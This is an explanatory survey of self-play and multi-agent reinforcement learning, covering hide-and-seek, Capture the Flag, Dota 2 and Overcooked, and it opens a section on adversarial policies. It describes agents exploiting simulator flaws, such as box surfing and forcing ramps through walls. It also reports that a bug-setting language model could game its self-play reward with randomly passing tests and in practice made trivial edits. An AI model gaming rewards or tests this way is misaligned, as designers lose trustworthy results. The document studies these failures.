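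Huang and colleagues also had three professionals play ROA-Star repeatedly and encouraged them to try different ways of finding its weaknesses, a test that AlphaStar's anonymous games had avoided. Each professional played 20 games against the version trained for 50 days, on one map and with Protoss on both sides. The agent beat one player 12–8 and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could beat it consistently. But it led all three early on, and its win rate fell as they got to know it. In the two drawn series, it must have lost more games than it won after that early lead, and 20 games may have been too few to show how much further its win rate would fall.

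## Hide-and-seek: tool use and physics exploits

The hide-and-seek agents that Baker and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2019 learned to build shelters, climb into them with ramps and take each other's tools away. They did this without human games to imitate, which AlphaStar had, or a shaped reward like OpenAI Five's. Some of the agents' methods relied on flaws in the simulator that the designers hadn't noticed.

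### The arena, the reward and the training

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world. It contains two ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and immovable walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. An agent can move, turn, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its view, but it also has range sensors on all sides.

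A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a *preparation phase*, in which the seekers can't move and no agent earns reward. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that leaves an 18-metre square gets −10. The reward doesn't depend on boxes or ramps.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents with PPO and self-play. A single network controlled every agent on both teams, but each agent had its own observations and memory. The discount factor γ was 0.998, which gives a horizon of 500 steps, more than twice the length of a game. At the first step, a reward due at the last step therefore still counts for 62% of its full value. During training, the value network received the complete state of the world, which the policy never got. AlphaStar also gave its value network information that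 its policy lacked.

### Six phases

The seekers first learned to chase and the hiders to run away. As the seekers improved, running stopped working, and anything that blocked the seekers' view became useful to the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders used the preparation phase to build a closed shelter by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.

Ramps had been of little use until the hiders began closing their shelters. Seekers then needed a ramp to get in, but they took another 75 million games to learn to drag one to the shelter, climb it and jump inside. The delay is understandable, because a seeker gains nothing by dragging a ramp only halfway.

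Within about 10 million games, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelter. Doing this earlier in training would have wasted preparation time, since the seekers didn't yet use ramps.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last phase, and for roughly 270 million games no new strategy appeared. But a lock stops the other team only from moving a ramp, not from climbing it. At about 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers call this *box surfing*. It is more roundabout than using a ramp directly, so it became worthwhile only once the hiders had locked the ramps away.

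In the final phase, before building their shelter, the hiders also locked the boxes they weren't using. This happened after 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The hiders' reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

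### Autocurricula

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, introduced the term *autocurriculum*, which they apply to both cooperation and competition. They contrast this with learning alone. Someone who places stones on an empty Go board to surround as much territory as possible has nothing more to learn after finding the best solution, a line along the edge. Adding an opponent turns this task into the game of Go.

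Leibo and colleagues claim only that the challenges may become more complex under certain conditions. In hide-and-seek, strategies accumulated instead of cycling as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Hiders in the last phase still built shelters and locked ramps, and they had added a third precaution.

Some researchers doubted that this was new. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that it was hardly surprising after Dota and StarCraft and that he saw "no groundbreaking methods". He is right about the methods, which were largely those of OpenAI Five. But hide-and-seek has an advantage as evidence because its reward is simple and, unlike OpenAI Five's, can't directly explain the agents' habits.

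### Securing the ramps in advance

The hiders lock the ramps during preparation, while the seekers can't move. This helps only later, when a seeker would otherwise climb into the shelter. The hiders lose no reward by doing it, because everyone earns zero during preparation, but it takes time they could have spent on the shelter, which is useless if it has a gap.

As in OpenAI Five, an action's advantage depended mostly on about the next 20 steps. If a hider locked a ramp at step 20, the first reward came 76 steps later and had a weight below 2%, so the value network had to learn that positions with locked ramps are good for hiders.

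In an experiment that supports this explanation, Baker and colleagues trained agents with a value network that received only what each agent could see. With the same amount of computation, these agents learned to use ramps but never learned to defend against them. A hider inside a shelter usually can't see a ramp at the far edge of the arena, so this value network may have been unable to connect the ramp's position with the hider's safety. Baker and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

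The hiders' planning also had limits. In one variant, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while hidden, and each new piece of food appeared at a random spot in a central square. The hiders learned to build a shelter around the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

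### What the progression depended on

Batch size strongly affected whether the agents learned to defend against ramps. The standard setting used 64,000 short pieces of play, each 10 steps long, for every update to a network of 1.6 million parameters. With this setting, the agents learned the defense after 132.3 million games and 34 hours, somewhat later than the 110 million games implied by the phases above. Halving the batch to 32,000 hardly changed the number of games they needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they didn't learn it within the number of games OpenAI allowed. One likely reason is that successful tool use is rare at first, so a small batch contains too few examples to stand out from the noise. Smaller batches might still have worked with more games.

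Agents also progressed further in more varied arenas. With randomly generated walls, all six phases appeared even with one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, larger teams reached only the fourth phase. One-on-one games without walls reached only the second, and the hider sometimes ran away carrying a box as a shield. Learning also took far longer when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team, or when Baker and colleagues changed the minimum number of long boxes.

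The designers' choices about walls, locks and boxes therefore strongly affected whether the agents learned to use tools. *SRL* (2023), which describes another group's system for large-scale reinforcement learning, reports the same first four phases, up to locking the ramps.

An autocurriculum can also stop being useful when one side sets the tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to insert bugs into real software and to repair them, which raised its score on a standard set of software problems by 10.4 percentage points. The model's reward for setting a bug was 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, or −0.8 if all or none of them succeed. With eight attempts per bug, the best success rate for the task-setter is about 20%. A clever enough task-setter could guarantee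 this rate with a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. It could also keep to one narrow type of task and adjust the difficulty, for example by asking for the product of ever longer numbers. Wei and colleagues conclude that the solver then "learns nothing useful" and that self-play stops making progress. This argument is theoretical, but their experiments showed a milder problem. When they simply told the model to insert bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes. They recommend basing the tasks on varied real code and limiting self-play so that the task-setter doesn't reach these strategies.

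### How the physics exploits worked

Box surfing is possible because the simulator applies a force directly to an agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Grabbing an object attaches it to the agent, so an agent that grabs the box it is standing on takes the box along when it moves. A person couldn't do this, because people move by pushing against whatever they are standing on. Pushing the box backwards would cancel their own forward motion.

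Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three other behaviours that surprised the researchers:

- Before there was a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and kept running with it. They could stay behind the box and never had to build a shelter.
- Hiders learned to remove ramps from the play area by abusing the way the simulator handles contact between objects. MobyGeek's *An Experiment From OpenAI Proves That Even Bots Cheat* describes them shoving ramps into walls at certain places. Simulators of this kind calculate motion in small time steps and often let objects overlap slightly before pushing them apart, so a hard push in the right spot can presumably force a ramp through a wall.
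- Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. The simulator probably resolved the collision with too much force, which threw the seeker into the air.

Baker and colleagues dealt with the endless running by adding the −10 penalty, which equals what a hider earns in ten hidden steps. In a simpler version of the arena, with a single fixed room, they also penalised agents for taking objects outside. They kept box surfing and reported it as the fifth phase. They list creating environments without such unwanted behaviour as a task for future research.

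Competition eliminated only some of these exploits, because self-play can counter an exploit only if the rules leave the other side a way to respond. Hiders could stop box surfing by locking the boxes, and they learned to do so with further self-play. But seekers have no obvious defence against a hider that pushes the ramps out of the world.

### Is box surfing an exploit?

Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six phases of emergent strategy, and also list it among the ways in which agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected box surfing and found it exciting.

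The seekers learned ramp use and box surfing in the same way. The algorithm reinforced both because they led to more reward, and nothing in the seekers' observations or reward marked one as legitimate and the other as a flaw. In both cases, the seekers earned reward as the designers intended, by seeing hiders. Calling box surfing an "exploit" therefore means that the simulator allowed something its designers didn't intend, and doesn't imply a different kind of learning or an intention to cheat.

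*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, distinguishes cases where a system satisfies its task as literally specified without doing what the designers wanted from cases where it breaks constraints that the designers believed their environment enforced. Box surfing and the vanishing ramps are of the second type, since the designers assumed that a locked ramp was useless and that walls were solid.

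In another experiment by Baker and colleagues, hiders found an unintended strategy that didn't rely on a flaw in the physics. Seekers earned reward by collecting food, and hiders lost as much as the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. This completely surprised the researchers, but they called it an "extremely efficient and effective strategy" and didn't include it among the exploits.

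A designer who wants skills for the real world still has good reason to treat ramp use and box surfing differently, because a robot could use a ramp to get over a wall but couldn't surf on a box. Box surfing also appeared hundreds of millions of games after ramp use, which suggests that longer training gives agents more opportunity to find any remaining flaws.

### Comparison with curiosity

Agents can also learn to handle objects without an opponent if they get a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Researchers call this *intrinsic motivation*, or curiosity. Baker and colleagues tested a simple version, *count-based exploration*, in which an agent's reward for reaching a state S is

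0.1/√N(S)

where N(S) is the number of times it has been in that state. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01.

The results depended on what counted as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents observed, the agent moved boxes much less. With that much detail, almost any small movement produces a new state, so the agent has less reason to push a box across the room. A second method, *random network distillation*, rewards an agent when one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states. With the full set of observations, it did only slightly better than the first method.

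Baker and colleagues conclude that rewarding curiosity requires a person to identify which features of the world are interesting, while self-play doesn't. This is a fair point about the reward, but their results show that self-play also depended on carefully chosen walls and locks. They also measured how far agents and boxes moved, which isn't the same as skill. An agent trained on curiosity had nobody to hide from and so no reason to build a shelter. Unsurprisingly, its behaviour looked aimless next to the hiders'.

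### How general was the tool use?

The agents coped with small changes to the game. They were trained with up to three hiders and two ramps, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually when Baker and colleagues increased these numbers to six hiders or four ramps. However, the hiders' reward also depends on how well the seekers play, and the situation was unfamiliar to them too. If the seekers also played worse, this would have hidden part of the hiders' decline.

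As a harder test, Baker and colleagues checked whether the agents could use their skills on other tasks. They created five single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, then compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek with agents pretrained by count-based exploration and agents trained from random parameters.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
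| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
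| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as random networks, but slightly slower to learn |

The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than networks that had never played. Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six phases. On the two building tasks, agents from the first phase, before any tool use, did about as well as those from later phases, so the gains on the blueprint task probably didn't come from tool use.

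Memory and navigation transferred better. Agents from the sixth phase did 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and finding their way back. First-phase agents were very good at counting objects, but later ones had lost the ability.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that the network had no separate skill of placing a box that another task could reuse. The test may also have hidden some of what the agents had learned. Before each task, the researchers reset the last layer of the networks, so the agents had to relearn how to turn their internal representations into actions. Most of the comparisons also used only three training runs. But even if the skill was still in the network, the agents couldn't readily apply it to a new goal. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in an interview with Quanta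 Magazine whether such work aims to produce the kind of problem-solving that lets people and animals handle new situations or to fit agents to one niche, which is closer to what the transfer results show.

Agents that already have general knowledge can learn the game much faster. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes agents built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. The agents played hide-and-seek from rendered images and, after each round, wrote advice for the agents in the next one. They began to build shelters and use ramps within a handful of games. *AgentGarten* contrasts its four rounds of learning with the millions that conventional reinforcement learning needs, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The foundation models presumably knew something about walls and ramps before their first game, while Baker and colleagues' agents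 had to discover what both were for.

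## Playing beside humans: Capture the Flag, Dota 2 and Overcooked

OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents trained with copies of themselves as teammates. A copy is easy to play with because it plays the same way and has adapted to teammates who do too. People are harder to play with, and three projects have tested how well such agents do it. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents trained in a population of 30, OpenAI Five trained only with itself, and agents for the cooking game Overcooked have trained with anything from a single copy to dozens of different partners.

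### Capture the Flag and its population of agents

Quake III Arena is a first-person shooter from 1999. In its Capture the Flag mode, two teams each have a base with a flag. A player scores a capture by carrying the other team's flag back to their own base while their own team's flag is there. Players can *tag* an opponent, who then drops any flag they are carrying and restarts at their own base. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

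In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play two-against-two games. Each agent saw only its own screen, an image of 84 by 84 pixels, and chose among 540 combinations of movements 15 times a second. Teammates could not exchange messages outside the game.

Thirty agents learned at the same time. For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then drew three others, with weights proportional to

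e^(−(p − 0.5)²/(2σ²)), where σ = 1/6

and p is the first agent's estimated chance of beating the other. An agent that it beats 80% of the time gets about a fifth of the weight of an equal. The system then split the four into teams at random, so an agent's partner was always another member of the population.

The maps also varied. The system generated a new maze for each indoor game and drew outdoor landscapes from a set of about 1,000. An agent therefore couldn't memorise a route to the flag, and teammates couldn't rely on a plan that worked on only one map.

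### Rewards that evolved

Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried self-play with the game's own scoring system, which gives 6 points for a capture and 1 for picking up a flag, but these agents stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players.

The main agents instead had their own internal rewards. Each had a table of weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the enemy capture a flag. The system regularly compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning. If an agent compared badly, it copied the better one's network, reward table and training settings, and most of the copied values then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%. Reinforcement learning improved each agent's play under its current reward table, while the copying spread tables that led to wins.

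The internal rewards mattered because the agents' horizon was only 6.7 seconds, with γ = 0.99 and 15 steps a second. A reward 30 seconds away counted for about 1% of its value, so a capture that far off could hardly influence the current action, and the agent needed rewards for events on the way to it. The short horizon didn't limit the copying, because that depended on the results of whole games. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for enemy captures doubled.

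### Following, defending and waiting

To find out what the agents did as a team, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recordings into two-second pieces and had a program sort them into 32 groups of similar behaviour. Some of these groups matched tactics that human players use, such as defending their own base, following a teammate who is carrying the flag, or waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear.

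The internal rewards partly explain these roles, which nobody assigned. Base defence became more common late in training, as the penalty for enemy captures rose. Following a teammate was very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The agents behaved most like people after 200,000 games. As training continued to 450,000 games, they became stronger and less like human players, which may have made them harder for a human partner to predict.

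In a separate test without opponents, two copies of an agent only had to fetch flags. Pairs of the final agent scored 37 flags a game, compared with 9 for agents trained by self-play on the game's points and 14 for agents trained in a population on the same points. Jaderberg and colleagues treat the score as a measure of cooperation, but it also depends on how well each agent finds its way around alone. Because both partners were copies of the same agent, the test also can't show how an agent copes with an unfamiliar partner.

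### The tournament with humans

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in five tournaments, with eight people in each. After two practice games, each person played seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, who could be people or agents. The players didn't know who was a person and who was an agent, and they weren't allowed to talk. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents.

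Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that the agents can therefore cooperate with teammates they have never met, but individual skill alone could explain the result. Their rating formula adds up the ratings of a team's members and has no term for teamwork. Under this formula, if replacing one agent with a human lowers the odds of winning to 1 to 19 (5%), replacing both lowers them to 1 to 361 (0.3%). With so few games, the formula would predict that only mixed teams beat the agents, even if the mixed teams' members didn't cooperate at all.

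The agents had better individual tagging skills than people. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and took about 0.26 seconds to try to tag an opponent who had just appeared, compared with 0.56 seconds. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than people did, so aim wasn't their only advantage. The 2018 paper reports win rates and captures for mixed teams but no ratings by the people who played in them.

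### Two testers look for weaknesses

In another experiment, two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, played as a team against the same pair of agents and looked for ways to exploit them. At first, they played only on one complicated map that the agents hadn't seen in training. After six hours, the testers could win consistently. They had drawn maps of the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their captures to avoid them.

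The testers then played on maps that changed every game. They found no strategy that won consistently, and even after twelve hours of practice they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. The agents still had habits, but the testers could no longer learn in advance where the agents would go. AlphaStar's opponents in anonymous games also had little chance to prepare. In both cases, the agent looked robust partly because people couldn't face the same situation repeatedly.

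### OpenAI Five as a teammate

OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself as teammates. At the event where it beat OG, OpenAI also showed a *cooperative mode*, in which well-known figures from the Dota 2 scene played on teams that each included three bots. The agent had no extra training for playing with humans. OpenAI had considered such a match at The International in 2018 but assumed it would need dedicated training, and was very surprised by how well the mode worked.

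In the best-known account of these games, Dota 2 presenter Sheever said that a bot playing the hero Viper "gave his life for me at some point". She said the bot tried to help her as if she knew what she was doing, although she didn't.

Sheever enjoyed having a partner who believed in her, but the agent's training may explain the Viper's behavior. By the end of training, its team spirit was 1, so a hero lost no more reward by dying than by letting a teammate die. Its teammates in training were also always as skilled as it was, so when one of them started a risky fight, joining in was usually sensible. The Viper may have misjudged what Sheever was about to do and responded to her mistake as it would have responded to a good move by a copy of itself.

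OpenAI measured little about how well its Dota 2 bots played with human teammates. Its post says that testers felt supported, learned from the bots and generally had fun, but it gives no win rates or other figures for mixed teams. In the showcase, both teams mixed humans and bots, so one of them had to win however badly its members cooperated. The public Arena later offered the same mode. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 18,689 people tried it, more than the 15,019 who played against the bots. These counts show interest in playing with the bots but don't measure how good they were as teammates.

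A useful test would give the same people several partners of equal individual skill and compare the teams' results. This would be hard in Dota 2, where a strong player can contribute a lot without coordinating closely with anyone. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) make this objection to both the Dota 2 and Capture the Flag results. So they built a simpler game in which two players constantly depend on each other.

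### Cooking soup in Overcooked

Their game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks on a small grid have to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

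Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by self-play and others in a population of three that practised with one another. They also recorded about 16 games of pairs of people playing together in each of five kitchens, and trained networks to imitate the players. They then trained a third kind of agent to play with one of these networks, which they call the human model. A second network, trained on different recordings, stood in for a human in the tests.

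The self-play and population agents did very well with partners from their own training. They scored much lower with the stand-in human, and struggled to match the imitation network, which had learned only by copying people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

Some drop in score is unavoidable with a clumsy partner, who delivers fewer soups whoever they play with. To measure how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the stand-in human. It scored less than the self-play agents did with copies of themselves, but far more than they did with the stand-in. The partner's weaker cooking therefore explains only part of the self-play agents' drop.

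Sixty people then played with the agents. Each person played in all five kitchens with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult | How the agent trained with the human model did with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tiny space and easily collide | Better than self-play and population agents, and better than two people together |
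| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is closer to different things | The same when it started on one side; on the other, it left most of the hard work to its partner |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks travel around a narrow ring | Better than self-play and population agents, and better than two people together |
| Forced Coordination | The cooks are in separate areas, and neither can deliver a soup alone | Less successful, because the human model was poor |
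| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it | Less successful, because the human model was poor |

The gap was smaller with real people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned how their partner behaved and worked around it, which the stand-in couldn't do. The researchers excluded 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the advantage over the population agents remained significant.

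In the recordings from Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for a soup from the top pot that never came. In those from Coordination Ring, it expected players to move in one particular direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, on each part of a task, and it kept bumping into people who went the other way until they gave up. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to the route its partner chose.

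### Why self-play settles on one convention

Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to show why such agents can beat strangers but not work with them. Suppose an agent in a zero-sum game chooses a move that earns it 3 points if the opponent replies perfectly and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that earns the team 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake. A partner's mistakes hurt the agent, unlike an opponent's, and they hurt it more if it planned on perfect play.

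The problem can also appear without mistakes. Like two people passing in a corridor, cooperating agents often have several equally good conventions to choose from, and once they share one, neither gains by switching alone. Suppose there are k such conventions and self-play settles on one at random. Each agent gets a perfect score with its copy, but two agents trained separately will match with probability only 1/k.

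More self-play doesn't help when agents have to cooperate. In a zero-sum game, an opponent that finds a weakness forces the agent to try something new. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that cooperation removes this pressure, so once two copies of an agent have found a convention that works, neither has a reason to explore another.

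Some conventions are also hard for an outsider to understand. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from others. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play. A human partner would think the hint was only about colour.

### Training with many partners

If the problem is that an agent has met only one convention, it could practise with partners that use others. Carroll and colleagues' population of three agents didn't provide that variety. Agents that train together have an incentive to agree, so a whole population can end up with a single convention. The Capture the Flag agents also trained together and copied one another, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as a limitation of their method.

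Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, kept the partners apart. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, starting each from different random parameters. Save each one before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with all of them.

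Partners trained separately learn different conventions, and the saved versions of each differ in skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to their habits. Training with them makes the agent easier to work with, whereas AlphaStar's league used stored opponents to make an agent harder to beat.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in their own version of the five kitchens, where the soup is tomato. They counted deliveries per game with partners that the agent had never met:

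| Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Only fully trained partners | Only fully trained partners, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier versions, the agent made fewer than half as many deliveries when paired with the imitation of human players. The number of separately trained partners mattered less. With four of them, each saved at three stages, the agent made 8.4 deliveries. It made 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128, so most of the benefit came from a small number of partners. The agent gained far more from four partners at three skill levels than from 32 experts, which suggests that it benefited as much from playing with weaker partners as from playing with partners who followed different conventions.

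One reason may be that people often stand still. Strouse and colleagues found that their human players rarely moved, which is unfamiliar to an agent that has trained only with busy experts. An untrained partner also gets in the way, so an agent that trains with one learns to walk around it. One participant in their study noticed that some agents went around people while others got stuck until the person moved.

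In that study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population of 32 agents learning together, or with a model of human play. They also preferred it as a partner, though its lead over the agent trained with the human model was narrow (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, it split its use almost evenly, with 55.5% going to the pot it used more. This was close to human habits, while the other agents used one pot far more than the other.

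The human model that Strouse and colleagues used for training was based on half of just five recorded games per kitchen, so the comparison shows that many artificial partners can be better than a weak imitation of people. The result seems to contradict Carroll and colleagues, who had argued that agents need to learn about humans to work with them, but it doesn't show that human data is useless. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human data with artificial partners.

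Random starting points don't guarantee that the partners will find different conventions, so later methods search for different conventions directly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which looks for conventions that work badly with one another. In a user study in Coordination Ring, people scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only method that beat this score (p = 0.045). The convention that plain self-play would have found suited only about half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

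### Varying the kitchen instead

All of these agents learned one kitchen at a time. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had already suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. They thought this might lead even self-play agents to learn more general habits, perhaps the ones people use. Jha and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 under the name *Cross-Environment Cooperation*.

The first experiment used a tiny game on an open grid, where two agents have to reach different green squares. Each step costs 1 point, and the agents earn 3 points for every step they spend on separate squares. If the squares are at equal distances, either agent can take either square, so agents trained by self-play settle on one arrangement at random. These agents did badly with partners from other training runs. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play handled new partners but failed when the squares or starting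 positions moved slightly.

Jha and colleagues then trained agents by self-play on random positions, leaving out the standard arrangement. On that arrangement, pairs of separately trained agents scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner. The perfect score is below 1 because reaching the squares takes three steps. Over 100 steps, that gives −3 + 97 × 2 = 191 out of a possible 200.

Training on new maps helps agents play with new partners, even though each agent still practised only with itself. A likely reason is that a fixed rule such as "red goes up" stops working when the squares move, while a rule such as "go to the square that is nearer to you than to your partner" works almost everywhere. The variety removes many arbitrary conventions and leaves rules that follow from the situation, which another agent in the same position would probably find too.

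For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10^17 solvable kitchens. Their agent and the agents they compared it with each trained on these kitchens for 3 billion steps. In a study with people, their agent scored higher than agents trained with populations of partners, and participants rated it the best partner of all the agents tested.

### Varying both

Training in many different kitchens still leaves agents with some arbitrary choices. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a game with two goals in which both agents have to go to the same goal and stay there. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions coped well with new positions, but their scores dropped with new partners because they had still formed conventions about which goal to choose.

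Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two remedies in a method called *Cross-Environment Co-Play*. They first trained a set of partners separately, each by self-play across many kitchens, and saved them at several levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with these frozen partners, again across many kitchens. If S(π, π′; m) is the score that policies π and π′ achieve together in kitchen m, the four methods differ only in what they average over:

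| Method | What the agent maximises | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | S(π, π; m) | Nothing |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Average of S(π, π′; m) over partners π′ | Partners |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | Average of S(π, π; m) over kitchens m | Kitchens |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Average of S(π, π′; m) over both | Partners and kitchens |

According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues had tried such a combination with standard networks, and it performed poorly. The new method adds a second task, in which the agent predicts the next state of the game. Training minimises the *prediction loss*

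L = −log p(s_(t+1) | z_t, a_t)

where s_(t+1) is the next state, a_t is the agent's own action and z_t is its internal summary of the game so far. The agent knows its own action but not its partner's, so it can predict the next state well only if it anticipates what the partner will do. Without this task, the agents coordinated clearly less well with partners from other training runs. The internal summary also contained information about how skilled the partner was.

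In the two-goal game, with new partners and new positions, the combined method scored about twice as much as training across positions alone. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Teams with the new agent had the highest average score, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never trained in either kitchen, while the agents from Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and two similar methods had trained specifically for each.

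These games are short and set in small kitchens, so it isn't clear that the approach would work in a game like Dota 2. Strouse and colleagues warn that covering the strategies in a more complex game might require an unrealistically large number of partners. Predicting the partner may reduce that number, but nobody has tested this in a game of that size.

Another limit is that the artificial partners are all trained for the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves there, so the partners all learn to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent has never trained with such a partner, and it spoils the person's soup.

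## Opponents trained to beat one agent: simulated robots and Go

People who looked for weaknesses in the agents described so far had a few hours, a few days or about twenty games. A program can search much longer, by playing millions of games against one agent and learning only how to beat it. Researchers have trained such programs against simulated wrestlers and footballers, and against KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. The KataGo experiments are the most thorough test so far of a superhuman agent trained by self-play.

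### Training against a frozen victim

Researchers call the agent under attack the *victim*. They freeze its network, so that it stops learning, and train an opponent against it by ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the victim's policy no longer changes, the opponent can treat it as part of the game's rules. If the opponent takes action a in state s, the next state s′ follows with probability

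T_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where π_v(b | s) is the probability that the victim takes action b, and T gives the effect of both actions together. A two-player game has become a one-player problem with a fixed target, so the cycling that troubles self-play can't occur.

The opponent's average score, minus the value of the game, is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a best response would do at least as well. AlphaStar's exploiters worked similarly, but DeepMind used them to improve the main agents during training.

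An opponent with a high win rate may simply play better than its victim, so the win rate alone doesn't show that it has found a particular weakness. Rerun, for example, won 98% of its games against OpenAI Five without training to exploit it. Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity, where the opponent beats the victim, the victim beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the opponent. An opponent that fits this pattern is an *adversarial policy*, which wins by provoking mistakes and has little skill of its own.

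### Winning by falling over

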